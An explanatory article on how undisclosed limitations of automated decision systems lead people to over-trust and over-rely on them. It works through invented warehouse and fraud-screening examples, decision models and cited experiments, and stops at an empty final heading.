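# Over-trust in automated decisions when a system's limits are not disclosed

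## What over-trust from undisclosed limits means

Over-trust in an automated system is the belief that the system is more reliable than it is. Employers, public agencies and shops use automated systems to rank job applicants, check benefit claims and look for theft or fraud. The people who act on the results often do not know the system's error rate or which cases it gets wrong, and when they trust it too much, its mistakes usually harm someone else. Much of the early research concerned pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, who could be hurt themselves when the automation failed, whereas personnel managers and benefits officers mostly do not face that risk.

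Suppose a warehouse buys software that compares the hours its staff claim with the times their badges open the doors. The software sorts badge records by calendar date, so a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 is split between two files. When the second file arrives late, the software compares eight claimed hours with two recorded hours and flags the worker for time fraud. The vendor has logged the fault to be fixed after complaints from two other customers, but nobody has told the warehouse. When a night worker is flagged, she tells her manager that she was at her post until six. He believes the software, and the warehouse dismisses her. Eight months later, she obtains the badge records through a tribunal, and the fault is discovered. The manager then stops opening flags, including those against people who really are overstating their hours.

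Although this case is invented, its setting is common. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed managers about algorithmic management tools, meaning software that takes over part of directing, monitoring or evaluating staff. In the United States, 90% said their firms provide at least one such tool. In four European countries, the share ranged from 76% in Italy to 81% in France.

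### The parties and the chain of steps

The firm that wrote the software is the developer, the organisation that builds or sells the automated system. The warehouse is the deployer, which uses the system to make or support decisions. The manager is the decision-maker, who acts on the output or approves it. The night worker is the affected person, the one the decision is about. She did not choose the system and does not see its output. The developer may be several companies. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes products that firms assemble from one another's models. No single firm controls the whole product, and the firm that sells it cannot probe a supplier's model as it could its own. So "the developer knows" may mean that a supplier's engineers know and the seller does not.

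The system's trouble with night shifts is a limitation, a condition under which the system is wrong more often than its users would expect. A high overall error rate also counts as a limitation. The flag against the night worker is a false positive, a case the system flags but should not.

A good average can obscure a limitation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the warehouse runs 10,000 shifts a month, 400 of them across midnight, and that workers pad their hours on 50 shifts, two of them overnight. The software catches all 50, but it also flags ten honest day shifts and 40 honest night shifts. It classifies 9,950 of the 10,000 shifts correctly, so the developer can truthfully advertise 99.5% accuracy. Yet half of its 100 flags are wrong, including 40 of the 42 against night workers.

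Disclosing a system's limitation has to mean telling a particular party about it in a form that party can use, which takes more than publishing a true figure. For a manager who acts on the system's flags, an entry on the developer's fault list is no disclosure at all, and "99.5% accurate" would probably make his decision worse. An instruction such as "Check the next day's file before acting on a night-shift flag" would be adequate.

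A system has a limitation that someone knows about or could discover, but no one tells the decision-maker. Over-trust follows, then overreliance, then a wrong decision that harms the affected person, and perhaps, much later, distrust. This sequence can stop at any step. For example, the manager might check the door log out of habit, or an appeal might reverse the dismissal before the worker loses any pay.

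Two things help to sustain this over-trust. One is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when the contrary information is correct. The worker had given the manager such information. The other is a lack of ground-truth feedback, which would show after a decision whether the system's output was correct. After the worker is dismissed, the manager's record shows one more fraud dealt with. Experimenters often tell participants the right answer after every round. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) included this feedback in its first experiment but removed it in a second, on the grounds that such prompt and clear confirmation may be uncommon in real use.

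### A belief and an act

Over-trust is something a person believes, whereas overreliance is acting on a system's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have been better. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long made this distinction. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

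Over-trust can occur without overreliance. A manager may believe the software is never wrong and still check the door log every time because company rules require it. Or he may have the same belief but never have time to consult the software.

People can also over-rely on a system without over-trusting it, and this is at least as important. A manager with forty flags to clear by Friday may approve them all while doubting half. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, mention error and the wish to avoid responsibility for a decision as other sources of overreliance. Overreliance, as defined above, can occur even when a person's trust matches the system's accuracy, because someone who knows that nineteen flags in twenty are correct,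 and sensibly follows them, will sometimes act on a wrong one.

Disclosure can therefore solve only part of the problem, because what it does is correct a mistaken belief. If the manager already doubts the software but signs because of the Friday deadline, telling him about the midnight fault may change very little.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. Lee and See distinguished calibrated trust from over-trust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust, where it falls short. They also asked how finely trust follows differences in capability between a system's functions and across situations. In the warehouse example, a manager who believes that half of all flags are right has the correct average, but he over-trusts the night-shift flags, of which about one in twenty is right, and under-trusts the day-shift flags, of which about five in six are.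 Trust therefore has to be calibrated case by case as well as on average, and users cannot achieve that from a single accuracy figure.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See's examples of over-trust include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, often because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In the warehouse, only 50 shifts in 10,000 are padded, so even a small rate of false flags fills half the manager's list, and when he finds out, he stops looking at it. Parasuraman and Riley also wrote of "abuse", where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for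 the effect on the people who must work with it. That term puts some of the blame on those designers and managers as well as the person who clicked "approve".

### Four ways a limit goes undisclosed

Sometimes a provider cannot disclose a system's error rate because nobody has measured it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, audited providers of AI recruitment tools and found that they had usually assessed accuracy before launch. One had made no formal assessment and relied on its tool being "at least better than random", so it could not have given a buyer an error rate. This was a mild case because the tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas, and recruiting managers were trained to understand this and could correct the grades.

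Sometimes developers know a system's limits and do not disclose them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as common across the industry. Developers know which safety problems arose while they built a model and how it performed on internal tests, but much of this stays undisclosed. Some of it is withheld for legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that sellers also have a commercial reason to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. Developers can also stay silent without deciding to conceal anything. In the warehouse case, an engineer wrote the fault down and nobody thought of the customers. The gravest known example of a developer's silence is the Horizon accounting system, whose figures the British Post Office used to prosecute people who ran its branches.

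A deployer can also learn of a system's limits without passing them on to its staff or the people affected. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged something close to this in a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters (FTC, 2023). According to the complaint, the first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and any responsibility for misidentification. The system computed a confidence score for each match, but the alerts on employees' phones generally left it out. Training materials mentioned false positives in passing or not at all. Rite Aid did not tell customers what the cameras were for, and instructed employees not to reveal it. The case is an imperfect example because some alerts did carry a vendor's warning that the match was only probable. It is also doubtful that the contract clause was useful disclosure,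 since Rite Aid's lawyers could learn from it who would bear the risk, but nobody could use it to tell which matches to doubt.

The last way a limit goes undisclosed is that it is published only where no decision-maker would read it. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, visited a US emergency call centre that had begun accepting text messages through machine translation, advertised for 55 languages. Language researchers take for granted that such systems do worse on languages with little training data and on text unlike their training data, but the supplier had given the call centre's staff no evaluation data. Colleagues of the researchers then tried the service in their own languages. In Arabic it was meant to handle only the formal standard variety, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in Devanagari script, while the local Nepali-speaking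 community texts almost exclusively in Latin letters. The dispatcher typically cannot read the original message, and the person texting is not told that a machine is translating. Model cards, short standard documents on a model's performance and limits, have existed for years, but Court and colleagues observe that commercial products seldom come with them. The trial was informal and involved only two speakers, so it gives no error rate, but it does show a mismatch that anyone who knew the community could have predicted.

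Real cases mix these. The call centre's supplier passed on no test results, and it is unclear whether the supplier had any. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A legal duty to disclose known limits won't reveal a fault that nobody has looked for, and dispatchers who have never heard of model cards get no help from a published one.

### Who is left uninformed

Any of the parties can lack the information, including the developer, and each could have done something different with it.

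| Party | What it could have done about the midnight fault |
|---|---|
| Developer, if it had tested overnight shifts | Mended the fault, or switched off flags for those shifts |
| Deployer | Kept night shifts out of the system, demanded a repair or bought another product |
| Decision-maker | Opened the second day's door log before acting |
| Affected person | Asked for both days' records and contested the flag before the dismissal |
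| Tribunal, regulator or trade union | Demanded the fault list and looked for other workers dismissed in the same way |

The affected person has the most reason to look for the fault but the least access to evidence of it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that developers and deployers hold over someone seeking evidence from them, including access to the model, the data behind it, internal design documents, and logs of its behavior in use. Access to the model is often critical because it allows direct testing. With a working copy of the warehouse software, the night worker's lawyer could enter a shift from 22:00 to 06:00, hold back the second file, and see the flag appear.

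### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can show why a reasonable person who lacks accuracy figures might rely on a system too much. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), for instance, derives how much people rely on a system from how accurate they expect it to be, though a model like this can't show that any manager actually reasons this way.

Controlled experiments can test whether missing information changes what people believe and do. They can give the accuracy figure to some participants and withhold it from others, so any difference in behaviour must come from the disclosure. They can also establish whether the advice made a difference. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants could answer alone first, then see the system's advice and revise. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone records what a manager thought before the system flagged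 a case. When a participant's first answer and the advice are both wrong, an older method of counting records overreliance, while a newer one excludes the case because the advice changed nothing. The experiments are limited in their realism, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, seven simulated the AI, and nobody loses a job because of a participant's wrong answer.

Audits can establish that a limitation exists, or that a developer has not tested for it or not published it. They provide little evidence of what happened next. The ICO's finding about the untested recruitment tool, for example, does not show whether any recruiter trusted it too much.

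Only inquiry and court records can trace one case through every step, with internal messages and sworn testimony about who knew what and when. They exist because harm came to light, so they cannot show how often such cases occur, and a complaint such as the FTC's gives only one side's allegations. Their counts may also be incomplete. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's employees recorded thousands of false positives between December 2019 and July 2020, but also that they entered no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts, so the true error rate is unknown. Incident collections are also limited to what people report. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, and found that overreliance made up a sustained share of these reports over the decade to 2025.

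Surveys reach many workplaces at once and record what people believe. Managers told the OECD that algorithmic management improves their decisions, but also that accountability is unclear and the tools' logic is hard to follow. The warehouse manager would also have reported better decisions if asked the day before the tribunal. Whether such a belief is over-trust depends on error rates, which the surveyed managers were in no position to supply.

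## Why missing information leads to too much reliance

People can over-rely on a system without being careless. Someone who does not know how often the system is right has to guess, and if she guesses too high, following it is reasonable given what she knows. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* models this with three probabilities.

### The three probabilities

The model concerns a single question with a right answer. A person can submit her own answer or the system's, and she earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so her expected payoff is simply the chance that the submitted answer is right. The probabilities are:

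- p_i, her own chance of being right, which the model assumes she knows
- p_a, the system's true accuracy
- p_e, the accuracy she expects the system to have

If a user is told the system's actual accuracy (p_a), she compares it with her own (p_i) and submits whichever answer is more likely to be right. If she doesn't know it, she has to estimate it, and she follows the system whenever her estimate (p_e) is higher than p_i. Her results then depend on the system's actual accuracy, even though it played no part in her choice.

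The table applies this to an imaginary benefits officer who judges 70% of claims correctly on her own.

| Case | She expects (p_e) | True accuracy (p_a) | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80% | 60% | Follows the system, 60% right | Uses her own judgement, 70% right |
| Harmless, correct belief | 80% | 80% | Follows the system, 80% right | The same |
| Harmless, over-trust | 95% | 75% | Follows the system, 75% right | The same |
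| Reverse | 60% | 80% | Uses her own judgement, 70% right | Follows the system, 80% right |

Over-trust causes harm in this model when the software's actual accuracy (p_a) is lower than the officer's own (p_i), but the accuracy she expects from it (p_e) is higher than her own. She would then do better without the software. Over-trust is harmless if she would follow the software even knowing its true accuracy. For example, an officer whose own accuracy is below 75% might expect 95% from software that achieves 75%, but she should follow it either way. When p_e equals p_a, disclosure tells her nothing new. If she expects the software to be less accurate than she is when it is actually more accurate, she ignores a system that would have helped her, and disclosure makes her rely on it more. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* derives this last case but could not test it, because its participants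 on average never expected less of the AI than its true accuracy.

Disclosure therefore changes the result only if p_i lies between p_e and p_a, and the gain is then the difference between p_i and p_a. It also follows that people do not respond to quality changes they cannot see. If a faulty update cut the software's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the officer would keep following it, and the additional errors would harm claimants.

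### When someone else bears the loss

In the model, the person who chooses also receives the payoff. This poorly describes a dismissal or benefit decision, where most of the loss from a mistake falls on the worker or claimant. The model also omits the option to check the system's output, which most decision-makers have. The following illustration uses invented figures and adds both the loss to others and the option to check.

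An employer uses software that flags workers for fraud. Checking a flag against the door records costs £50 and always reveals whether the flag is wrong. Acting on a wrong flag costs the employer £2,000 and the worker £20,000. A manager who considers only the employer's money will check a flag if he thinks more than 2.5% of flags are wrong, because 2.5% of £2,000 is £50, the cost of a check.

Suppose he believes that 1% of flags are wrong. He then expects to lose £20 by acting on an unchecked flag, which is less than the cost of checking it, so he never checks. If he learns the true rate, he will start checking only if it is high enough to make the expected loss greater than the cost of a check.

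| True share of wrong flags | Expected loss to the employer per unchecked flag | Expected loss to employer and worker together | What the informed manager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £20 | £220 | Does not check |
| 2% | £40 | £440 | Does not check |
| 10% | £200 | £2,200 | Checks |

If the true error rate is 10%, disclosing it is enough to make the manager check, and nothing else in the example would. If the true rate is 2%, he learns that flags are wrong twice as often as he thought but still does not check, although spending £50 on a check would avert an expected loss of £440. Once the worker's loss is counted, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.23%, but disclosure alone does not lead the manager to check unless the rate is above 2.5%.

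Other measures could work in that range. If the employer had to compensate wrongly dismissed workers in full, its own threshold would fall to 0.23%. If a check cost £30 instead of £50, a manager who knew the true rate was 2% would check. A rule requiring him to check every flag would work whatever he believed.

The illustration is generous in having the manager treat the employer's money as his own. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) drop that assumption in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, an employee can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result, and the employee's own loss from failure differs from the institution's. Some employees hand over work and check it less than the institution needs, even though they know exactly how accurate the system is and reason without error. Those who are poor at spotting the system's mistakes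 are most prone to this, since checking gains them little. When employees in the model believed that a 65% accurate system was 70% accurate, work deteriorated across a wider range of employees. Over-trust thus worsens a problem that would exist without it. The model does not include the people affected by an institution's decisions, such as a dismissed worker or a refused claimant, who would be one step further from the person deciding than the institution is.

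*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who searches a draft that may contain an error. The longer she looks, the more likely she is to find it, with diminishing returns. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later, often of someone else's time. Lijo divides the five minutes of searching by the 590 minutes saved by catching an error, and concludes that checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain one. This assumes the reviewer counts all 600 minutes, including other people's. If she counted only 60, the same formula would give a threshold of 10%, and she would pass every draft unchecked from a system she knew was wrong one time in twelve.

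Lijo also calculates the time lost to over-trust. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. These figures hold when errors are common enough that even the over-trusting reviewer does some checking.

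Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none with the true rate. The experiment shows that a false error rate can lead a reviewer with explicit costs to check less and miss errors, but it is not evidence about people.

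Some evidence suggests that people rely less on AI when they have a personal stake in the result. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants over-relied less when a correct answer earned them a larger bonus. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants paid for accuracy relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. Both studies rewarded the person making the decision, so they do not measure how much weight people give to a stranger's loss.

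### Why the mistaken belief can last

A manager who believes that 1% of a system's flags are wrong checks none of them, so he cannot discover that the true figure is 10%. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates this problem with 400 people who repeatedly work alone, accept an AI answer or verify it. Those who verify an answer learn whether it is correct, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker signal that makes the system look better than it is.

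The simulated people can also see what their colleagues do. When seeing colleagues accept the system's decisions unchecked made doing the same more attractive, an index of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Sharing only their experiences of the system brought people's beliefs closer together but left the index almost unchanged. Biswas assumed these influences and did not measure them in a workplace, so the simulation shows only that they would be enough to stop a group from checking. In the model, making colleagues' checks visible reversed the effect.

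A careful manager could avoid this problem by checking a random sample of flags. If one flag in ten is wrong, thirty checks would cost £1,500 and have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The rule of checking a flag only when that single case justifies it leaves out what the check would show about later cases. Confirming that a system is good takes many more checks. By the standard statistical rule that Lijo uses, the employer would need to check 299 flags without finding an error to be 95% confident that no more than 1% are wrong. At £50 each, those checks would cost almost £15,000, whereas a developer that had already done comparable tests could share the result for almost nothing.

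### How a true figure can mislead

The warehouse software was 99.5% accurate, yet half its flags were wrong. The gap between a tool's overall accuracy and the accuracy of its flags can be much wider. Suppose an employer screens 10,000 workers for fraud, 1% of them are guilty, and the tool flags 90% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. It would flag 90 guilty workers and 495 innocent ones, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong even though it classified about 95% of workers correctly.

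| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The tool classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 workers correctly, so it is about 95% accurate. Yet 495 of the 585 people it flags (85%) are innocent, because innocent workers outnumber guilty ones by 99 to one. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a tool that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate.

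A manager who hears that a system is "95% accurate" may well conclude that a flagged worker is 95% likely to be guilty, when the true figure is about 15%. In the model, the relevant p_a is 15%, and the advertisement has raised p_e to 95%. The harmful case then applies to anyone whose own judgement falls between the two, which must be nearly everyone.

The mistake also affects how much checking seems worthwhile. If acting on a wrong flag still loses the employer £2,000, a manager who thinks 5% of flags are wrong expects to lose £100 by acting on one. He would pay £50 to check the door records but not £500 for a proper investigation, even though the actual expected loss is about £1,690.

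Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, illustrate it with breast-cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Even physicians often give a figure close to the 80% detection rate instead. Counts such as "495 of the 585 people flagged" make the problem easier than percentages do, though von Felten and colleagues point out that people still have to do some arithmetic. A developer or deployer can do it for the manager and tell him that about 85 in every 100 flags are wrong.

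The developer cannot work out the share of wrong flags alone, however, because it depends on how common fraud is at each employer. If 10% of the workers were guilty, the same tool would flag 900 guilty and 450 innocent people, and only a third of its flags would be wrong. The developer can supply the rates at which the tool flags guilty and innocent workers, but somebody has to estimate the share of workers who are guilty, and the employer may not know it.

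### Where people and systems depart from the model

The model assumes that people know their own ability, but they often do not. Participants in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* read game-show transcripts and had to pick which of three contestants was telling the truth. Unaided, they were right about 35% of the time, but their average confidence in their guesses was above 60%. Those who learned that their AI adviser was 60% accurate were right 46% of the time, although they would have reached 60% by always following it. They rated their own guesses at about 60% too, so the adviser seemed to offer them little.

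Overconfidence in one's own judgment gives some protection against a bad system, but it leads people to neglect a good one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to under-rely on AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but reached only 49.8% accuracy with its help. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a recommendation that conflicted with their own answer. Erlei and colleagues found that even fully informed participants delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and described transparency as "necessary but not sufficient". Their finding concerns underuse of good systems, whereas disclosure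 falls short in the dismissal illustration because the manager does not bear the worker's loss.

A person's confidence in her own judgement may also shift when she sees the system's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. This made self-assessment worse for people who were already overconfident, but less so than the AI. A person's estimate of p_i therefore depends partly on the system she is supposed to be comparing herself with.

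Another simplification is that the system has the same accuracy, p_a, in every case. Real errors cluster, as they did on night shifts in the warehouse example. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI is right in two thirds of cases and a person follows it in two thirds. Every decision is right if she corrects it in exactly the third it gets wrong, but only one in three is right if she overrides it only where it was right.

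Disclosure can be more useful than the earlier illustration suggests if errors are clustered. In that illustration, 2% of all flags were wrong, and the manager had no reason to check any of them. But suppose that all the wrong flags come from night shifts, which account for a tenth of the total. Then one night-shift flag in five is wrong, and the employer's expected loss on each night-shift flag is £400. If the manager is told this, he will check those flags even if he considers only the employer's interests, and this protects workers whose flags he would not have checked if he knew only the overall rate.

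People do not easily find such patterns themselves. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 participants to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from AI models trained on either balanced data or data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced model disrupted participants' ability to follow good advice and resist bad advice. With the balanced model, that ability could improve over time.

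Time pressure can lead a manager to approve flags he doubts, and in the illustration it does so by raising the cost of checking. If he has to give up other work to check a flag, checking may cost £250 instead of £50, and he would act on the flag without checking it even if he knew that 10% of flags were wrong. Huang and colleagues find something similar when they limit the employee's time. Some people who would have done the work by hand no longer have time to, so they give it to the system and don't check its output.

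Experiments offer partial support. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. In an experiment with 316 participants, those under time pressure over-relied on the AI more when they saw its recommendation before answering than when they received other kinds of help. This difference did not appear without time pressure. An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, which switched the timer on and off for the same people, gave mixed results. Participants who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after it was removed, which suggests that habits formed under pressure may persist after it ends.

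Fear of blame discourages people from disagreeing with the system even when checking it takes no effort. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who decides whether to release a defendant and knows how reliable the algorithm is. The judge suffers an extra personal loss if he releases someone against the algorithm's recommendation and the defendant then offends or fails to appear in court.

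If detaining a harmless defendant and releasing a dangerous one are equally bad, the judge should release anyone whose risk is at most 50%. But if wrongly overruling the algorithm brings him an extra loss as large as the harm itself, his limit falls to one third whenever the algorithm recommends detention. If he has taken that recommendation into account and puts a defendant's risk at 40%, he still detains the defendant because he fears the repercussions of overruling the algorithm. Telling him more about its accuracy would not help. McLaughlin and Spiess propose instead that the algorithm make no recommendation in the cases where it is least certain, so that the judge has nothing to overrule.

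## Experiments that hide or reveal an AI system's accuracy

The model in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* implies that people who don't know how accurate an AI system is will follow a bad one about as often as a good one. The researchers tested this on 545 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays members of the public to take part in studies.

### The same advisers with and without a figure

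The task was to pick the one honest contestant out of three from transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show. The language model GPT-4 did this for 132 transcripts and was right in 56% of them. The researchers used these guesses to make three "advisers", each with guesses for five transcripts. GPT-4 had been right on one, two or three of the five, so the advisers were 20%, 40% and 60% accurate. The worst adviser was less accurate than random guessing, which is right a third of the time.

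Each participant had one AI adviser. Participants first made their own guess for each of the five transcripts, then saw the AI's guess next to theirs and chose which to submit. Before they chose, the researchers told about half of them how many of the five the AI had got right. The others knew only that an AI had read the same transcripts. Participants earned $3 if their final answer for one randomly drawn transcript was right.

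| Adviser's accuracy | Stated to participants? | First answers right | Switched to the AI's answer | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 22% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 14% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 25% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 23% | 46.2% |

The switching column gives the share of all transcripts on which people replaced their own answer with a different answer from the AI. When the AI's accuracy was hidden, people switched about equally often whichever adviser they had, as the model predicts. Stating the accuracy reduced switching to the two weaker advisers' answers but made no significant difference with the best adviser.

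The participants' expectations explain this pattern fairly well. In the hidden groups, people estimated on average that the AI had got about three of the five right, or 60%, whichever adviser they had, and those who gave higher estimates switched more. They gave these estimates only at the end, when someone who had just switched might want to think well of the adviser. The researchers therefore ran extra groups of 30 people who gave their estimates before seeing any of the AI's guesses and could earn $1.50 for a correct estimate. The average was again about 60%. The best adviser's true accuracy was also 60%, so disclosing it only confirmed what people already believed.

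### How firm the five-point loss is

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, when participants weren't told the worst adviser's accuracy, their own accuracy fell from 30.1% to 25.5%. Participants who were told lost only 0.4 points, based on the rates in the paper's table, although its text describes a gain of that size. This is the main evidence that hiding a poor system's accuracy does harm, but it is weaker than it first appears.

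Both groups finished at about 25% correct, so the harm shows only in comparison with people's own first answers. Before the researchers told anyone about the AI, the uninformed group got 30% right and the informed group 25%. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, but it is as large as the loss itself. The informed group also had less room to fall, because always following the worst adviser would bring anyone to 20%, which is ten points down from 30% but only five down from 25%.

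The drop in switching does not explain the whole difference either. Informed participants switched about 37% less often. If each switch had lowered their accuracy as much as it did for uninformed participants, they would have lost about 2.9 points instead of 0.4. The rest of the difference must come from which answers they chose to replace, or from the lower starting accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that disclosure changes behavior than that it improves accuracy. The results with the 40% adviser give some further support for an improvement in accuracy, because informed participants finished significantly higher (44% against 37.5%), although neither group's accuracy changed significantly from its first answers.

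The results for each adviser also come from just five transcripts. The worst adviser's five were hard for people too, who got only 28% of them right unaided. Comparing the hidden and stated groups is still fair because both read the same five, but a different five might have given a different loss. In the extra groups, asking people beforehand to estimate the AI's accuracy also significantly changed both the switching and the loss with the worst adviser.

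Even the participants who knew that the AI was right one time in five switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts. They were right 25% of the time. Because the AI's choice was wrong 80% of the time, they would have had a 40% chance of being right if they had ruled it out and picked at random between the other two contestants. Few people would work out this strategy from an accuracy figure alone.

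### Earlier work on stated accuracy

In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied what happens when people learn how reliable an automated aid is. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach compared the accuracy people are told about with the accuracy they observe. The difference matters at work, where a manager may have the vendor's accuracy figure but be unable to see which of the system's flags were right. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites the 2019 study to support the claim that people usually rely more on AI they perceive as highly accurate.

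Publishing a system's accuracy may not restrain reliance on it, even when the accuracy is poor. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people had to spot deceptive texts with a machine's help. Some saw only the machine's prediction, while others also saw a statement of its accuracy. People trusted the machine less when the stated accuracy was lower, but the decline was fairly small. Those told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss between "deceptive" and "genuine", still trusted it more than those who saw no figure.

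People may take any accuracy figure, even a low one, as a sign that somebody has tested the system. If so, a vendor could increase reliance on a poor product by truthfully publishing its accuracy. But the effect is not dependable. In a later deception-detection experiment, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines combined with an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust. In the game-show experiment, a low figure reduced reliance, possibly because participants were told how the AI had done on the five transcripts in front of them rather than given a general score.

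### When somebody else pays for the error

The game-show participants could lose only their own bonus. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) put participants in a position closer to that of a manager handling fraud flags. In the study, 986 people each wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Another 2,040 people each judged whether a single statement was a lie. Judges earned £0.50 for being right and knew that an accusation would reduce the writer's pay.

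The researchers trained an algorithm on the statements, and it classified 67% correctly, against 46% for judges working alone. They told the judges who might use it that it performed better than humans on average, without giving a figure. This was true, but it left out that the algorithm correctly classified 81% of the lies and only 53% of the true statements, so it labelled almost half of the honest statements as lies.

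The judges were split into four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, one always saw its prediction, and one could buy the prediction for £0.05. Judges in the fourth group could ask to buy the prediction but never received it. The table omits that group and adds a hypothetical judge who always follows the algorithm. The shares are calculated from the accusation rates and the accuracy of accusations that von Schenk and colleagues report.

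| Judges | False statements they called lies | True statements they called lies |
|---|---|---|
| Had no algorithm | 16% | 23% |
| Could buy its prediction | 33% | 31% |
| Always saw its prediction | 37% | 24% |
| Would obey it every time | 81% | 47% |

Judges who always saw the prediction caught more than twice as many lies as those without it, with almost no increase in accusations against honest writers. They were also wary of it, making an accusation only 40% of the time when the algorithm predicted a lie. When judges had to pay to see the prediction, about a third did so, and they followed 85% of its lie predictions. In this group the share of honest writers accused rose from 23% to 31%, though with about 255 true statements in each group, that increase is only just larger than chance would readily produce.

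Judges who asked for a prediction and received one made accusations in 58% of cases, compared with 28% for those who asked and were refused, so the buyers were not simply more inclined to accuse people. People who seek out a system's predictions, as an employer does when it pays for fraud software, seem to be the ones who act on them. But a manager who sees the software's flags without having chosen it may be more like the wary judges.

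No group learned how often the algorithm accused honest people, so the experiment cannot show how disclosing that rate would have affected judges. Judges who estimated that false accusations were rare were more likely to ask for the prediction, which hints that disclosure might have changed their choice. However, they gave these estimates after learning whether their own verdict had been right, which may have influenced their answers.

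In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found, less reassuringly, that merely knowing advice came from an AI led participants, who were also paid according to their decisions, to over-rely on it. They followed the advice even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, which frequently harmed third parties as well as themselves. The label "AI" apparently led them to expect competence, much as the game-show participants assumed 60% without any evidence.

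### Hiring recommendations with an undisclosed bias

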